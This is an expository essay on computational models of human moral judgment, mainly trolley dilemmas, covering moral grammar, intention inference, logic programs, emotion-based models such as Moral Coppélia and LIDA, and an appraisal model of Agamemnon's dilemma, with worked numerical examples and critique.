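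Philosophers have had trouble with the loop too. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who invented the case, doubted that a bit of extra track could make a major moral difference. Frances Kamm tried to defend the verdict that turning the trolley is permissible by distinguishing what an agent does *in order to* hit the man from what she does *because* the trolley will hit him. On Kamm's view, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and is willing to do so only because the man will stop it from coming back. A diagram of causes alone cannot represent this fine distinction.

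### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail made the most ambitious attempt to explain these judgments by rules. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he compares moral knowledge with knowledge of a language. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people similarly judge acts by rules they have never put into words. He explains a large class of trolley cases with only two rules, a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. In law, battery is harmful or offensive contact with another person's body.

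On this theory, the mind converts the story into a structured description of the act. Mikhail (2023) draws these descriptions as trees, with a central line running from the agent's bodily movement through the means to the end, and side effects branching off. In the switch case, the central line runs from throwing the switch to turning the train to preventing five deaths. The train's collision with the worker, which is a battery, and his death are both on the side branch. In the footbridge case, the central line contains three batteries, because the agent touches the man, throws him, and causes the train to hit him. His death is still on the side branch. Mikhail can therefore explain why people object even though the plan doesn't require the man to die.

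In a 2013 draft, *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail defines harmful battery formally, partly with machine ethics in mind. The basic definition has three elements:

Harmful battery = [act, intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact]

A fuller version also requires that the victim did not consent and that the agent had no legal privilege, such as self-defence. These conditions allow the theory to account for reasons that a fitted weight would miss. If the man on the footbridge begged to be pushed, he would have consented, and the act would no longer fit the fuller definition. Researchers could derive this prediction without collecting new answers, though they would need them to test it.

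When Hauser and colleagues asked participants to justify their judgments, most could not give a reason that accounted for the pattern. One respondent whom Mikhail quotes wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." This difficulty gives the theory some support, since one would expect it if the rules are unconscious. But one would also expect it if a flash of emotion at the thought of pushing someone produced the judgment, so it doesn't decide between the two explanations.

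Mikhail has a better argument against the emotional explanation. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case and "impersonal" ones, and found that the personal ones produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Mikhail found that 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas described what a court would initially treat as deliberate battery or murder, and two more involved rape or sexual battery. Only five of the 19 impersonal ones involved battery, and only one of those was deliberate. The rest included tax evasion, insider trading and vaccination policy. The comparison therefore didn't separate the effect of personal contact from that of violent crime. Mikhail concludes that people first classify an act as battery and then react emotionally. His objection to the stimuli seems right, but it doesn't establish that order, since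 a strong emotion could equally come first.

People may also follow the pattern of double effect without having any such rule. Cushman (2014) accepts that the doctrine describes a consistent feature of human judgment, but observes that most psychological theories explain the feature as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. A grammar could then predict people's verdicts well but misdescribe how they reach them.

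The greatest weakness of moral grammar as a computer model is that Mikhail draws the trees himself, deciding which events to include, which of them are batteries, and what the agent's goal is. Once the tree is complete, applying the two rules is easy. Even the legal concepts took an expert years to define. Mikhail's early work used a textbook definition of battery as unpermitted, unprivileged contact, and he later realised that it left out harmfulness and the requirement of a voluntary act.

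### Inferring intentions from actions

Observers usually have to infer what someone intended from what he did. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of a man who raises his hand and hits a woman who has just stood up. We blame him much more if he meant to hit her than if he was eagerly raising his hand to answer a question. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that computes intentions instead of requiring the modeller to specify them.

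The model represents a situation as an influence diagram, a network that links the agent's decisions to events and the events to gains and losses of utility. It then works in steps:

1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility for the agent.
2. List what the agent can foresee happening if the plan goes well.
3. Delete some of the foreseen events, with the utilities attached to them, and find the best plan again.
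4. If the best plan changes, count the deleted events as intended, keeping to the smallest set that has this effect.

If each life is worth 1 and throwing a switch has a tiny negative value, the agent in the switch case gains 5 by saving the five workers and loses 1 by killing the other man. She would still throw the switch if the man weren't there, so she doesn't intend to hit or kill him. Without the five, she would have no reason to throw it, so she does intend to save them. In the loop case, throwing the switch would be pointless if the trolley didn't hit the man, because it would go on to kill the five, so the agent intends to hit him. She doesn't intend to kill him, because her best plan would be the same if he survived.

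The method also applies to plans with several steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a trolley heading for one person. Throwing a first switch sends it towards five people, and throwing a second sends it on to an empty track. Someone who judged the first throw by itself would be horrified. In the model, the best plan includes both throws, so nobody dies, and saving all six people counts as intended. The researchers expected people to find the first throw permissible, but did not report an experiment on this case.

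To infer intentions from a single act, the model generates many possible agents with different motives. Most value other people's lives, and a few want to kill. The model then discards those who would not have acted as the real agent did. If Hank turns a trolley from five people onto one, nearly all the remaining agents wanted to save the five. If he turns it from one person onto five, killers make up a much larger share of the remaining agents. The inference changes again if the one person is Hank's brother, because Hank may simply value his brother more than strangers. The model assumes a fairly high chance, 55%, that an agent puts loved ones first, and that such an agent values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

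One hundred people judged eleven versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. They said whether it was permissible for Hank to throw the switch, and whether he did it to kill the people on one track or to save those on the other. In every version, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They found saving the brother less permissible the more strangers were sacrificed. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

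The fit is excellent, but it does not test the doctrine of double effect. In all eleven versions, hitting the people on the side track does nothing to save anyone else. The experiment shows that the model can detect probable malice and favouritism from the numbers on each track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only that the prediction for the loop case went in the right direction.

Their formula does poorly when applied directly to the loop case. It gives 80% of the weight to the probability that the agent intended harm and 20% to the number of lives saved. With the published parameters, an act that saves four more people than it kills scores about 0.87 if the agent certainly intended no harm, and about 0.16 if she certainly did. If hitting the man counts as harm, the loop case should score near 0.16, though 56% of Hauser's participants and 72% of Awad's approved. If only killing counts,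 it should score the same as the switch case, which is too high. The comparison is rough, because the parameters came from different participants judging different cases. Either way, the model gives the loop and footbridge cases the same score, because it doesn't account for physical force.

A single weight for intention may also not work everywhere. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, reviewed evidence that people rely on mental states to different degrees depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, whether they are under time pressure, and whether the offence concerns harm, purity or loyalty. This reliance also varies by culture, and people in some societies consider it difficult or improper to guess what is in another person's mind. A weight of 0.8 may therefore suit American internet users judging a trolley accident but be quite wrong for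 a village elder judging a broken taboo.

### Analogy and logic programs

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, presents MoralDM, a program that takes a description of a dilemma and produces a decision without further help, using both rules and analogy. Its rules depend on whether the dilemma involves a sacred value, meaning something that people are unwilling to trade, such as a human life. If it doesn't, MoralDM picks the outcome with the higher utility. If it does, the program becomes less sensitive to quantities and tends to choose inaction. In one test case, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save a thousand people, but a hundred in the first camp would die. The difference between a hundred and a thousand matters little to someone who believes that one must never cause a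 death, and MoralDM imitates this by treating the two numbers as roughly equal.

MoralDM also stores dilemmas it has already solved. Given a new one, it looks for a stored case with a similar causal structure and applies the same decision. Dehghani and colleagues tested it on problems from published psychological experiments and found that it improved as it collected examples. Analogy is an attractive way to handle cases that no rule covers, but its results depend on what the descriptions contain. If the loop case is described only by the lever, the tracks and the numbers, it will look most like the switch case, but adding why the trolley stops will make it look more like the footbridge case.

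The designers knew about this problem, so they had a language-processing program convert the stories into logic to avoid tailoring the input to get the answers they wanted. This was better than writing the logic by hand, but somebody still had to rewrite each story in simplified English, and the program's background knowledge determined which events it recognised.

Other researchers have used formal logic to make every step of the reasoning visible. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) gives a program general rules about which events start, end or prevent which conditions. The program works out what caused what before it applies ethical rules such as double effect, so a programmer can change the ethical rules without describing the trolley case again. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu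 and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic, with symbols for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. An automated theorem prover checks each clause of the doctrine, including whether the good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount. The prover can also check the plans of a system that somebody else has built.

Unlike a table of weights, logic programs like these can give a reason for each verdict. They were not meant to predict how many people would agree, and a program that outputs only "permitted" or "forbidden" can't represent a 56 to 44 split in opinion. Their verdicts also depend on small choices in how the writer describes a case. In the footbridge case, if she enters "the trolley hits and kills the man" as one event, his death counts as a means. If she enters the collision and the death as two events, his death counts as a side effect, and the ban on harmful means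 applies only if she has marked the collision as harmful.

Using a language model for this work has not always helped. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when writing their stories, so they had to generate the two versions separately and have a person supervise that stage. GPT-4 was a 2023 model, and later ones may well do better. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, went further towards removing the need for someone to describe the case. Their model judges agents in moving visual scenes, using an intuitive theory of physics to work out what caused the outcome and an intuitive theory of mind to infer what the action reveals about the agent. Three experiments supported its predictions. But such scenes don't show whether a man on a bridge consented or whether the agent had promised to protect him.

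### When people make exceptions

All these models apply a rule to a case. People also decide that a rule need not apply, or that an act is wrong even though no existing rule forbids it. Picking one wildflower in a park does no noticeable damage, but we may still object by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2021) turned this question into a model in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*.

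Suppose a fisherman wants to use a new hook that catches far more fish. The lake can support three people with such hooks, but with ten it would soon be empty. Nobody else will use one. A model based only on the consequences of his act allows it, since one hook does no harm. A universalizing model instead counts how many people would *like* to use the hook, and compares the present state of the lake with its state if all of them did. Although the real consequences are the same either way, this model treats the act as acceptable if only one other person is interested, because the fish would survive, and as wrong if twenty are, because the fish would die out.

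Levine and colleagues used fishing stories of this sort and found that adults' judgments followed the number of interested people, as the model predicts. Children showed a comparable pattern. This is hard to explain by outcomes, which did not change, or by a fixed rule, since no rule prohibited the hook. The model doesn't use information about the agent's intentions either, but its answer depends heavily on who counts as interested. The experimenters stated the number in the story, whereas a person by a real lake would have to guess it. Universalization also helps little in trolley cases, where the harm does not build up as more people act.

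Another way to decide whether to make an exception to a rule is to imagine what the people affected would agree to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this virtual bargaining in *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024). In some of their stories, a man can earn a large sum by damaging his neighbour's property, but has no time to ask the neighbour. Most of us would expect the neighbour to let him repaint a mailbox in return for a share of the money, but not destroy the house. The researchers argue that people simulate such a negotiation and permit the act if it would succeed. They report that this explains participants' judgments better than either fixed rules or total benefits.

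Virtual bargaining works less well when the agreement would require someone to die. If the six people in a trolley case bargain after learning their positions, the one who would be killed refuses, whether on the side track or on the bridge. If they bargain before learning their positions, all six should agree to the sacrifice, because it raises each person's chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. Either way, the switch and footbridge cases get the same answer. To reproduce the difference in people's verdicts, a model of agreement would need another reason why people object more to the push, such as a wish not to live among others who might use physical force on them.

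*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Levine and colleagues, extends the approach from explaining people to designing machines. It proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach, using quick shortcuts such as standard rules in ordinary situations and more careful simulation when the case warrants it. It does not test whether the resulting decisions match people's. Simulating a negotiation also requires knowing who is affected and what each of them wants, which the experimenters had supplied in their stories. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues had already turned to language models as possible accounts of these judgments, since such models can take the story itself as input.

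## How can a model let emotion affect the choice?

People object to pushing the man off the footbridge partly because it uses him as a means and partly because it takes physical force. These reasons don't explain why the objections can outweigh saving five lives. Many psychologists think the objections get their strength from emotion, and several programmers have built models on that idea. The programmers have to specify what produces the emotion and how much it counts against everything else.

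### Two processes in the brain

The idea draws heavily on a 2001 scanning study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. They found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case. As an explanation, they suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses more emotion than the thought of throwing a switch, and that this emotion changes the judgment.

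They developed the suggestion into a dual-process theory. A slow, controlled process compares the number of lives and favours the sacrifice in both cases. A fast, automatic emotional process opposes harming someone at close quarters, so it responds only in the footbridge case. As Cushman (2013) explains in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, the theory also accounts for why the footbridge case is harder, since the two processes conflict only in that case.

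Brain scans can't show that an emotion causes a judgment, but other evidence comes closer. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps bring feelings into decisions, are less likely than others to reject the sacrifice. A drug that raises serotonin makes people more likely to reject it. A distracting mental task slows down people who approve of the sacrifice, as expected if approval takes effort. All three effects appear only in personal dilemmas. This is fairly strong evidence that more than one process is involved. However, Mikhail objects that most of Greene's personal dilemmas describe violent crimes, which still makes it hard to say what the emotional process responds to.

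The division between emotion and reason has not held up very well. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to act unless they also care about saving more people, so the process that counts lives must involve some feeling. The process behind the objection to pushing must also analyse the situation, since it has to detect bodily force and distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. Cushman notes that even supporters of the theory regard the contrast between emotion and cognition as an imperfect placeholder.

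*Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that reason and affect differ in how much they contribute to a judgment, not in kind. Its example is a German police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, who had a suspect threatened with pain in the hope of finding a kidnapped boy. People react to the case at once, regardless of the law, and their reaction may conflict with the legal principles they cite afterwards. A modeller can accept this and still use two processes, but needs a better way to distinguish them.

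### Learning to dislike an action

Cushman proposes that one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. He takes the distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and programs learn from reward and punishment. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on what has followed it in the past, without storing the reason. A model-based learner uses a picture of causes and effects to predict an action's outcome, and values the action accordingly. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett, who led the serotonin experiment, made a similar proposal in the same year.

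The simplest rule for updating a stored value is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a girl's parents scold her whenever she shoves someone. Let each scolding be a reward of −1, the learning rate be 0.5, and the initial value of shoving be 0. That value falls to −0.5 after one scolding, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three. The changes get smaller because she increasingly expects the scolding. Years later she stands on the footbridge and predicts that sacrificing one person to save five would be worth +0.5 overall. If she adds the two values, pushing the man scores −0.375 and she refuses. Throwing the switch scores +0.5, because nobody has ever scolded her for throwing a switch.

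These numbers are invented, but the girl's aversion comes from events unrelated to trolleys, unlike a weight fitted to the survey averages. Researchers can also look for such an aversion outside trolley dilemmas. Cushman describes an experiment in which people shot someone with a fake gun or hit a plastic baby doll against a table. The blood vessels in their extremities narrowed, a sign of aversion, although they knew that nobody would get hurt. The vessels narrowed less when participants only watched, or made similar movements that did not look harmful. If participants had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them just as much.

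In another study, people rated how much it would upset them to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent action that causes no injury, and to see a footballer break his leg, an injury without a violent action. Those who most disliked the idea of the harmless stabbing were more likely to reject sacrifices in dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Dislike of seeing injuries predicted their judgments weakly or not at all. The theory could also explain why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. Both lead to a death, but only poisoning involves an action that people are averse to performing.

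These experiments are better evidence that an aversion to actions exists than that punishment produced it. Hardly any participants can have been punished for shooting someone, so the aversion must have spread from other actions, or come from instruction or from watching others. People can also easily learn to avoid harming others without experiencing the outcome, which fits a model that predicts outcomes from their causes better than one that stores a record of punishments.

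The loop case is also difficult to model. The bystander throws a switch in both versions, so an aversion to throwing switches can't explain why more of Hauser's participants allowed the one with the heavy object. The modeller would have to make the agent averse to steps in a plan as well, such as making a train hit someone. The agent would then need to understand the plan before it could feel the aversion.

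### Moral Coppélia

The Dutch program Moral Coppélia doesn't learn its aversions. It predicts how each option will make it feel and weighs this against its duties. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, built the part concerned with duties, for use in healthcare. It scores an action by adding up, over all duties, how well the action serves the duty multiplied by how much the duty matters:

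Morality(action) = Σ belief(action serves duty) × ambition(duty)

Beliefs about how an action affects a duty run from −1 (completely frustrates it) to 1 (completely serves it). Respect for the patient's autonomy has an ambition level of 1, avoiding harm 0.74, and doing good 0.52. The later version adds justice, with the lowest priority.

One patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines. Trying again to persuade him goes somewhat against his autonomy but prevents harm and does good, so it scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.76. Another patient refuses the same drug because of a long-standing religious belief, so his decision is fully autonomous. Accepting his refusal scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so the program would still try to persuade him. Medical ethicists think this is wrong, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that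 gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. They needed the rule because a finite weight had failed to represent a nearly absolute principle, as we would expect from Sivill's argument.

With this rule, the program agreed with expert ethicists on all six test cases. The agreement is less impressive because the same experts supplied both the case descriptions and the verdicts, and because one answer depended on a very small margin. In that case, a patient with a disfiguring growth on his face refused simple surgery, and the program favoured trying again only because doing good had a weight just above 0.5. At a weight of 0.49, it would have accepted his refusal.

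Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, then connected these duties to an existing model of emotion, Silicon Coppélia. The agent works out three scores for each action. One is the morality score. Another is expected utility, which uses the same kind of multiplication but for the agent's own goals. The last is the expected emotional state, which it calculates in two steps:

1. Expected emotion = (1 − persistence) × the level the agent believes the action will cause + persistence × its present level.
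2. Expected emotional state = 1 − the weighted sum of the gaps between the desired and expected level of each emotion.

An agent might believe, for instance, that shoplifting leads to an excitement of 0.6. If it wants to be that excited, shoplifting improves its emotional score. The agent finally chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction:

Satisfaction = *w*₁ × morality + *w*₂ × expected utility + *w*₃ × expected emotional state

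An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the trolley cases. The agent is calm, wants to feel no distress, and has a persistence of 0.2. It believes that pushing the man would cause a distress of 1, and that throwing the switch or doing nothing would cause 0.4. It has no personal stake, so expected utility is left out, and the other two scores each have a weight of 0.5.

| Option | Morality | Expected distress | Emotional state | Satisfaction |
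|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Push the man | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

If the agent considered only morality, it would both throw the switch and push the man. With the emotional score included, it throws the switch but does not push the man. Pontier and colleagues report the same pattern from their own simulations. Adding affect allowed the system to reproduce people's different reactions to the two cases, which it could not do with the duties alone.

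The simulation shows that a difference in emotion is enough to change the choice. It isn't evidence about where the emotion comes from, because the modeller supplies the emotion. In the example, the agent refuses to push only because I set its distress to 1 for pushing and 0.4 for using the switch.

Pontier and colleagues attribute the emotion to closeness, since the man on the footbridge is nearby and the people on the track are far away. Greene's later experiments count against this, because people objected much less when a trapdoor dropped the man than when someone pushed him, even when he was just as near. The healthcare example in *Moral Coppélia* uses "close" in a different sense. A carer who would normally leave one patient waiting to feed five others would refuse out of love if the one were her own daughter, even if the girl were in another building.

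In a better test, 153 people estimated how likely they would be to commit a crime in four scenarios, and rated how risky it seemed and how bad they would feel. They also completed a measure of honesty and humility. Pontier and colleagues gave each participant a matching agent, in which perceived risk determined the expected utility, bad feelings the emotional score, and honesty and humility the weight of morality. They tuned the model on half the participants and used it to predict the choices of the other half. The full model predicted better than versions with only the moral, rational or emotional part. *Moral Coppélia* describes the full model's error as "relatively low" but gives no figure.

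Testing on new participants guards against the risk that the full model did better only because it had more parameters to adjust. But the participants reported the emotions they expected to feel, so the test doesn't show that the program can predict what someone will feel. Someone who has just said she would feel terrible about a theft may also be reluctant to admit she would probably commit it. And a temptation to steal is usually a conflict between morality and self-interest rather than a moral dilemma.

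### Empathy as a multiplier

Wilson and Scheutz, in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (2015), distinguished between the trolley cases without using emotion. Their model lists the facts that hold at each stage of an action, such as "the trolley hits one person" and "five people are alive", and gives each fact a positive or negative utility. If a fact is a means to the goal, the model multiplies its utility by a number greater than 1. It then adds up the results. In the footbridge case, pushing someone has a negative utility, and the multiplier makes it more negative because the push is a means to saving the five.

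The totals for six trolley cases correlated at 0.949 with the permissibility ratings that Mikhail had reported. The fit is close, but it rests on only six cases, and Wilson and Scheutz ordered the utilities by intuition and coded the stages by hand. Their model and Moral Coppélia both distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, so reproducing that distinction can't show whether a model needs emotion.

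They introduced empathy to explain why answers to the switch case change with the identity of the person on the side track. Empathy multiplies the utility of whatever happens to that person, and is itself the product of three parts:

- Cognitive empathy, meaning recognition of what the person feels. The model assumes fear in every case.
- Emotional empathy, meaning the sharing of that feeling. This is 1 + *c* × genetic relatedness, where *c* is a constant.
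- Prosocial concern, meaning motivation to help. This is larger for a two-year-old than for anyone else.

If *c* is 2 and concern for a two-year-old is 1.5 times the usual level, a stranger's death counts at its normal value, an adult brother's counts double, and a two-year-old son's counts triple. When the lone person's age and relationship to the participants varied, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the percentages of people who would throw the switch. Another comparison replaced kinship with membership of the participant's own group, and the model correctly ranked killing the group member as the least popular option.

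The labels on these numbers imply much more than the model calculates. The value labelled emotional empathy is a measure of kinship, and the value for recognised fear is a constant. Kleiman-Weiner's model reproduced favouritism towards a brother without empathy, just by giving him a higher value. Wilson and Scheutz acknowledge that they need more evidence that empathy produces the effect, and plan to test their account of empathy separately from moral judgments.

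### Feelings that direct attention

In LIDA, a general model of human thought, feelings do more than change the final score. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, explains how LIDA could handle moral decisions. LIDA follows global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner's information becomes available to all the others. The agent repeats a cycle of perceiving, attending and acting five to ten times a second.

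A feeling in LIDA is a node in a network, with a positive or negative value that varies in strength. A strong feeling helps the information connected with it win the competition for attention. It then makes some actions more likely than others, and can affect how the agent carries them out, as when an angry person squeezes a drink can too hard. Feelings also strengthen learning, but interfere with it when they are too strong.

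Harder decisions take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues imagine someone who wants to copy the expensive program Photoshop from work onto a home computer:

1. A process called a proposer brings the idea of copying it to attention, and a timer starts.
2. An objector recalls the rule against stealing, which stops and resets the timer.
3. A supporter replies that most of the use would be for work, and the timer starts again.
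4. If the timer runs out before anyone objects again, the agent copies the program.

Each restart allows slightly less time, so the agent becomes impatient and eventually stops arguing with itself. If the agent often applies the rule against copying, the rule can become linked to negative feelings, which later suppress the proposal before any argument begins. LIDA can thus turn a reasoned objection into an automatic aversion without the punishment that the girl in the earlier example received.

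LIDA covers more of a human reaction than the other models, including noticing the problem and wavering over it, but it is mainly a design. Its developers had implemented only parts of it, and the Photoshop argument illustrates how it should work, not what a program did. Wallach and colleagues say that a complete LIDA would have to be built and tested to find out whether it shows moral competence. The current design doesn't predict how many people would push the man. Its feelings also wouldn't always improve its choices, since a negative feeling toward outsiders can become a prejudice.

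### Emotion or one more number?

Any emotion in a computer program will involve numbers, and *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* argues that mathematical models can reveal hidden components of a decision. But someone could rename the emotional score in the trolley example "penalty for pushing" without changing any of the agent's choices. To justify the word "emotion", the score should have causes and effects that a penalty for pushing would not.

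Emotions normally arise from what happens to an agent and what it cares about, so the program should compute them from events. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues propose moral agents that would develop social emotions by interacting with others, drawing on their perception of harm and signals from their own bodies. Researchers could then test an emotion outside the dilemma, for example by checking whether an agent that recoils from pushing someone also recoils from stabbing an actor with a stage knife.

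Emotions also outlast the events that caused them and influence unrelated decisions. In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. Everyone faced the same dilemma, so no fixed weights on its facts could predict the difference. Moral Coppélia carries emotion over, but this need not affect what it chooses. If the agent in the trolley example began with a distress of 0.5 instead of 0, its expected distress would rise by 0.1 for every option, so all three satisfaction scores would fall by 0.05 and its choice would stay the same. LIDA seems better suited to explaining the comedy result, because in LIDA a feeling can change which considerations reach the agent's attention.

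However, a comedy clip is no reason to push anyone, so a model that reproduced its influence would fit human behaviour better but be less sensitive to reasons. Other effects of emotion would make an agent more sensitive to reasons. Wallach and colleagues expect that a moral agent would need processes that detect the facial and vocal expressions of the people its actions affect. Such an agent might notice that the man on the bridge is terrified, even if nobody had included his terror in a list of features. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether a feeling that exists only as a symbol or formula would have its full influence on the agent's choice. Whether the agent must feel anything for its reaction to be sincere is a separate question.

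## Can an agent represent inner conflict and remorse?

Moral Coppélia uses expected feelings to choose between options, but it adds them to duty and self-interest in a single score, which can't show whether the agent is torn. This is a problem for designers of characters in games and interactive stories, because an audience expects a father who sacrifices his daughter to suffer over the decision, before and after he makes it. *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2012) proposes a model of a character who recognises a dilemma, has conflicting emotions about it, and uses those emotions to decide.

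### Detecting a dilemma

Battaglino and Damiano's model adds values and emotions to a standard design for software agents, in which an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent's beliefs include what it expects to happen and what it thinks other agents value. Its desires are goals, and its intentions are plans for reaching them. Each value has a priority and a condition that violates it. For a father who values his daughter's life, that condition is her death. A value is at stake when its condition holds or the agent expects it to hold.

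The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Update its beliefs and check which values are at stake.
2. Adopt a goal of restoring each of those values.
3. Find plans for these goals, and predict which other values each plan would violate.
4. Check whether any of the plans conflict.
5. Predict the emotions each plan would cause, and choose the plan with the best balance.
6. Carry out the plan's next action.

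Two plans form a dilemma when each restores a value that the other violates. Carrying out one must also reduce the other's chance of success to zero, since otherwise the agent could restore one value now and the other later. Battaglino and Damiano call this crossed pattern a chiasmus.

The definition handles Plato's borrowed weapon quite well. If the owner will recover, the borrower can keep the weapon now and return it later, so there is no dilemma. If the owner will never recover, the model detects a dilemma, although hardly anyone would find the decision difficult. The model does not yet consider the values' priorities, so it detects dilemmas in the broad sense, not only genuine ones.

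Detection also depends on how the modeller divides the values. If Sophie has a separate value for each child's life, saving one child restores one value and violates the other, so the model detects her dilemma. If she has a single value that the death of either child violates, neither plan can restore it, so the model does not detect the dilemma.

### Agamemnon's choice

Battaglino and Damiano illustrate the model with Euripides' play *Iphigenia in Aulis*. Agamemnon's fleet, bound for the Trojan War, is stuck at Aulis without wind. A seer tells him that the goddess Artemis will send wind only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. The stranded fleet puts at stake the value he places on his country. Sacrificing Iphigenia would restore that value but violate the value he places on her life, and sparing her would do the reverse.

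The emotions come from an appraisal theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. People feel pride when they approve of their own action by their own standards, and shame when they disapprove of it. Battaglino and Damiano treat the character's values as those standards, and calculate:

Pride = Σ priority × steps × probability of success, over the values the plan restores

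Shame = Σ priority × (1 − *l*) × steps × probability of success, over the values the plan violates

Utility = pride − shame

Here "steps" is the number of actions in the plan, and *l* is the chance of restoring the violated value later, which is 0 in a dilemma.

Agamemnon gives his country a priority of 0.8 and his daughter 0.9. Each plan has two steps and a 0.5 chance of success, and multiplying these two numbers gives 1. If he considers only his own values, he spares her.

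Agamemnon then considers the values he shares with others. Menelaus, Ulysses and the fleet also care about the country, and the model weights each by how close he is to them: 1 for Menelaus, 0.5 for Ulysses and 0.3 for the fleet. This raises the country's priority to 0.8 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.24. Nobody else in the example shares the value he places on Iphigenia, so her priority stays at 0.9.

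| | Sacrifice Iphigenia | Spare her |
|---|---|---|
| Own values: pride | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Own values: shame | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Own values: utility | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| With shared values: pride | 2.24 | 0.9 |
| With shared values: shame | 0.9 | 2.24 |
| With shared values: utility | 1.34 | −1.34 |

He now chooses the sacrifice, and writes to Iphigenia telling her to join him. (The paper prints the winning utility as 1.24, but this is a slip in the subtraction and doesn't affect the choice.)

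### What the emotions contribute

The emotions make no difference to what Agamemnon chooses. When the two plans have the same length and the same chance of success, the formulas reduce to:

Utility of sacrifice = steps × probability × (country − daughter)

Utility of sparing = steps × probability × (daughter − country)

One utility is the negative of the other, so the agent always follows the value with the higher priority. A program that compared 2.24 with 0.9 would make the same choice without calculating pride or shame. The length of a plan and its chance of success don't affect the choice, because one utility would still be positive and the other negative. Agamemnon would choose the sacrifice even if the plan had a 1% chance of success, because the model multiplies both the pride and the shame by that 1%.

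The emotions are more useful than the utilities for representing how he feels. Suppose he had to choose between two minor errands with priorities of 0.1 and 0.2. The utilities would be −0.1 and 0.1, the same as when he considers his daughter's life on his own, but his pride and shame would be 0.2 or less instead of 0.8 or more. Because the model keeps pride and shame as separate totals, it can distinguish a man who is torn from one who hardly cares, as Flanigan and Si's model also does. An animator could use the two totals to decide how much the character's voice should shake.

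The model is much less successful with remorse. In the play, Agamemnon regrets his letter and writes another telling Iphigenia not to come. To reproduce this, Battaglino and Damiano remove the shared values from his beliefs after he sends the first letter, and his country's priority falls back to 0.8. Iphigenia is now on her way, so the sacrifice has a 0.9 chance of success, with a pride of 1.44 and a shame of 1.62. Its utility is −0.18, while sparing her still has a utility of 0.1, so he changes his mind.

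If the modellers had left the shared values in place, the sacrifice would have scored 2.41 and Agamemnon would have gone ahead with it. His change of heart therefore comes from their removal of those values, not from his shame or anything he learned. The play can reasonably be read as showing that he follows his peers in public and his conscience in private, but to model that, the program would need its own rule for when other people's values stop influencing him. The 2012 model also has no emotion called remorse, only pride and shame. Since Agamemnon no longer thinks the sacrifice is the better option, his remorse is not moral residue, which remains after a choice the agent still considers justified.

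### Self-reproach after a choice

The following year, Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, extended the model to personal goals and made the agent appraise its actions again after carrying them out. The agent keeps a record of what has changed and whose action caused the change. Its emotions then follow from a few rules:

- It feels pride if its own action has restored a value, and self-reproach if its action has violated one.
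- It feels joy if it has achieved a personal goal, and distress if a personal goal has failed.
- It feels remorse if it has reason for both self-reproach and distress.

Similar rules produce admiration, anger and gratitude towards others.

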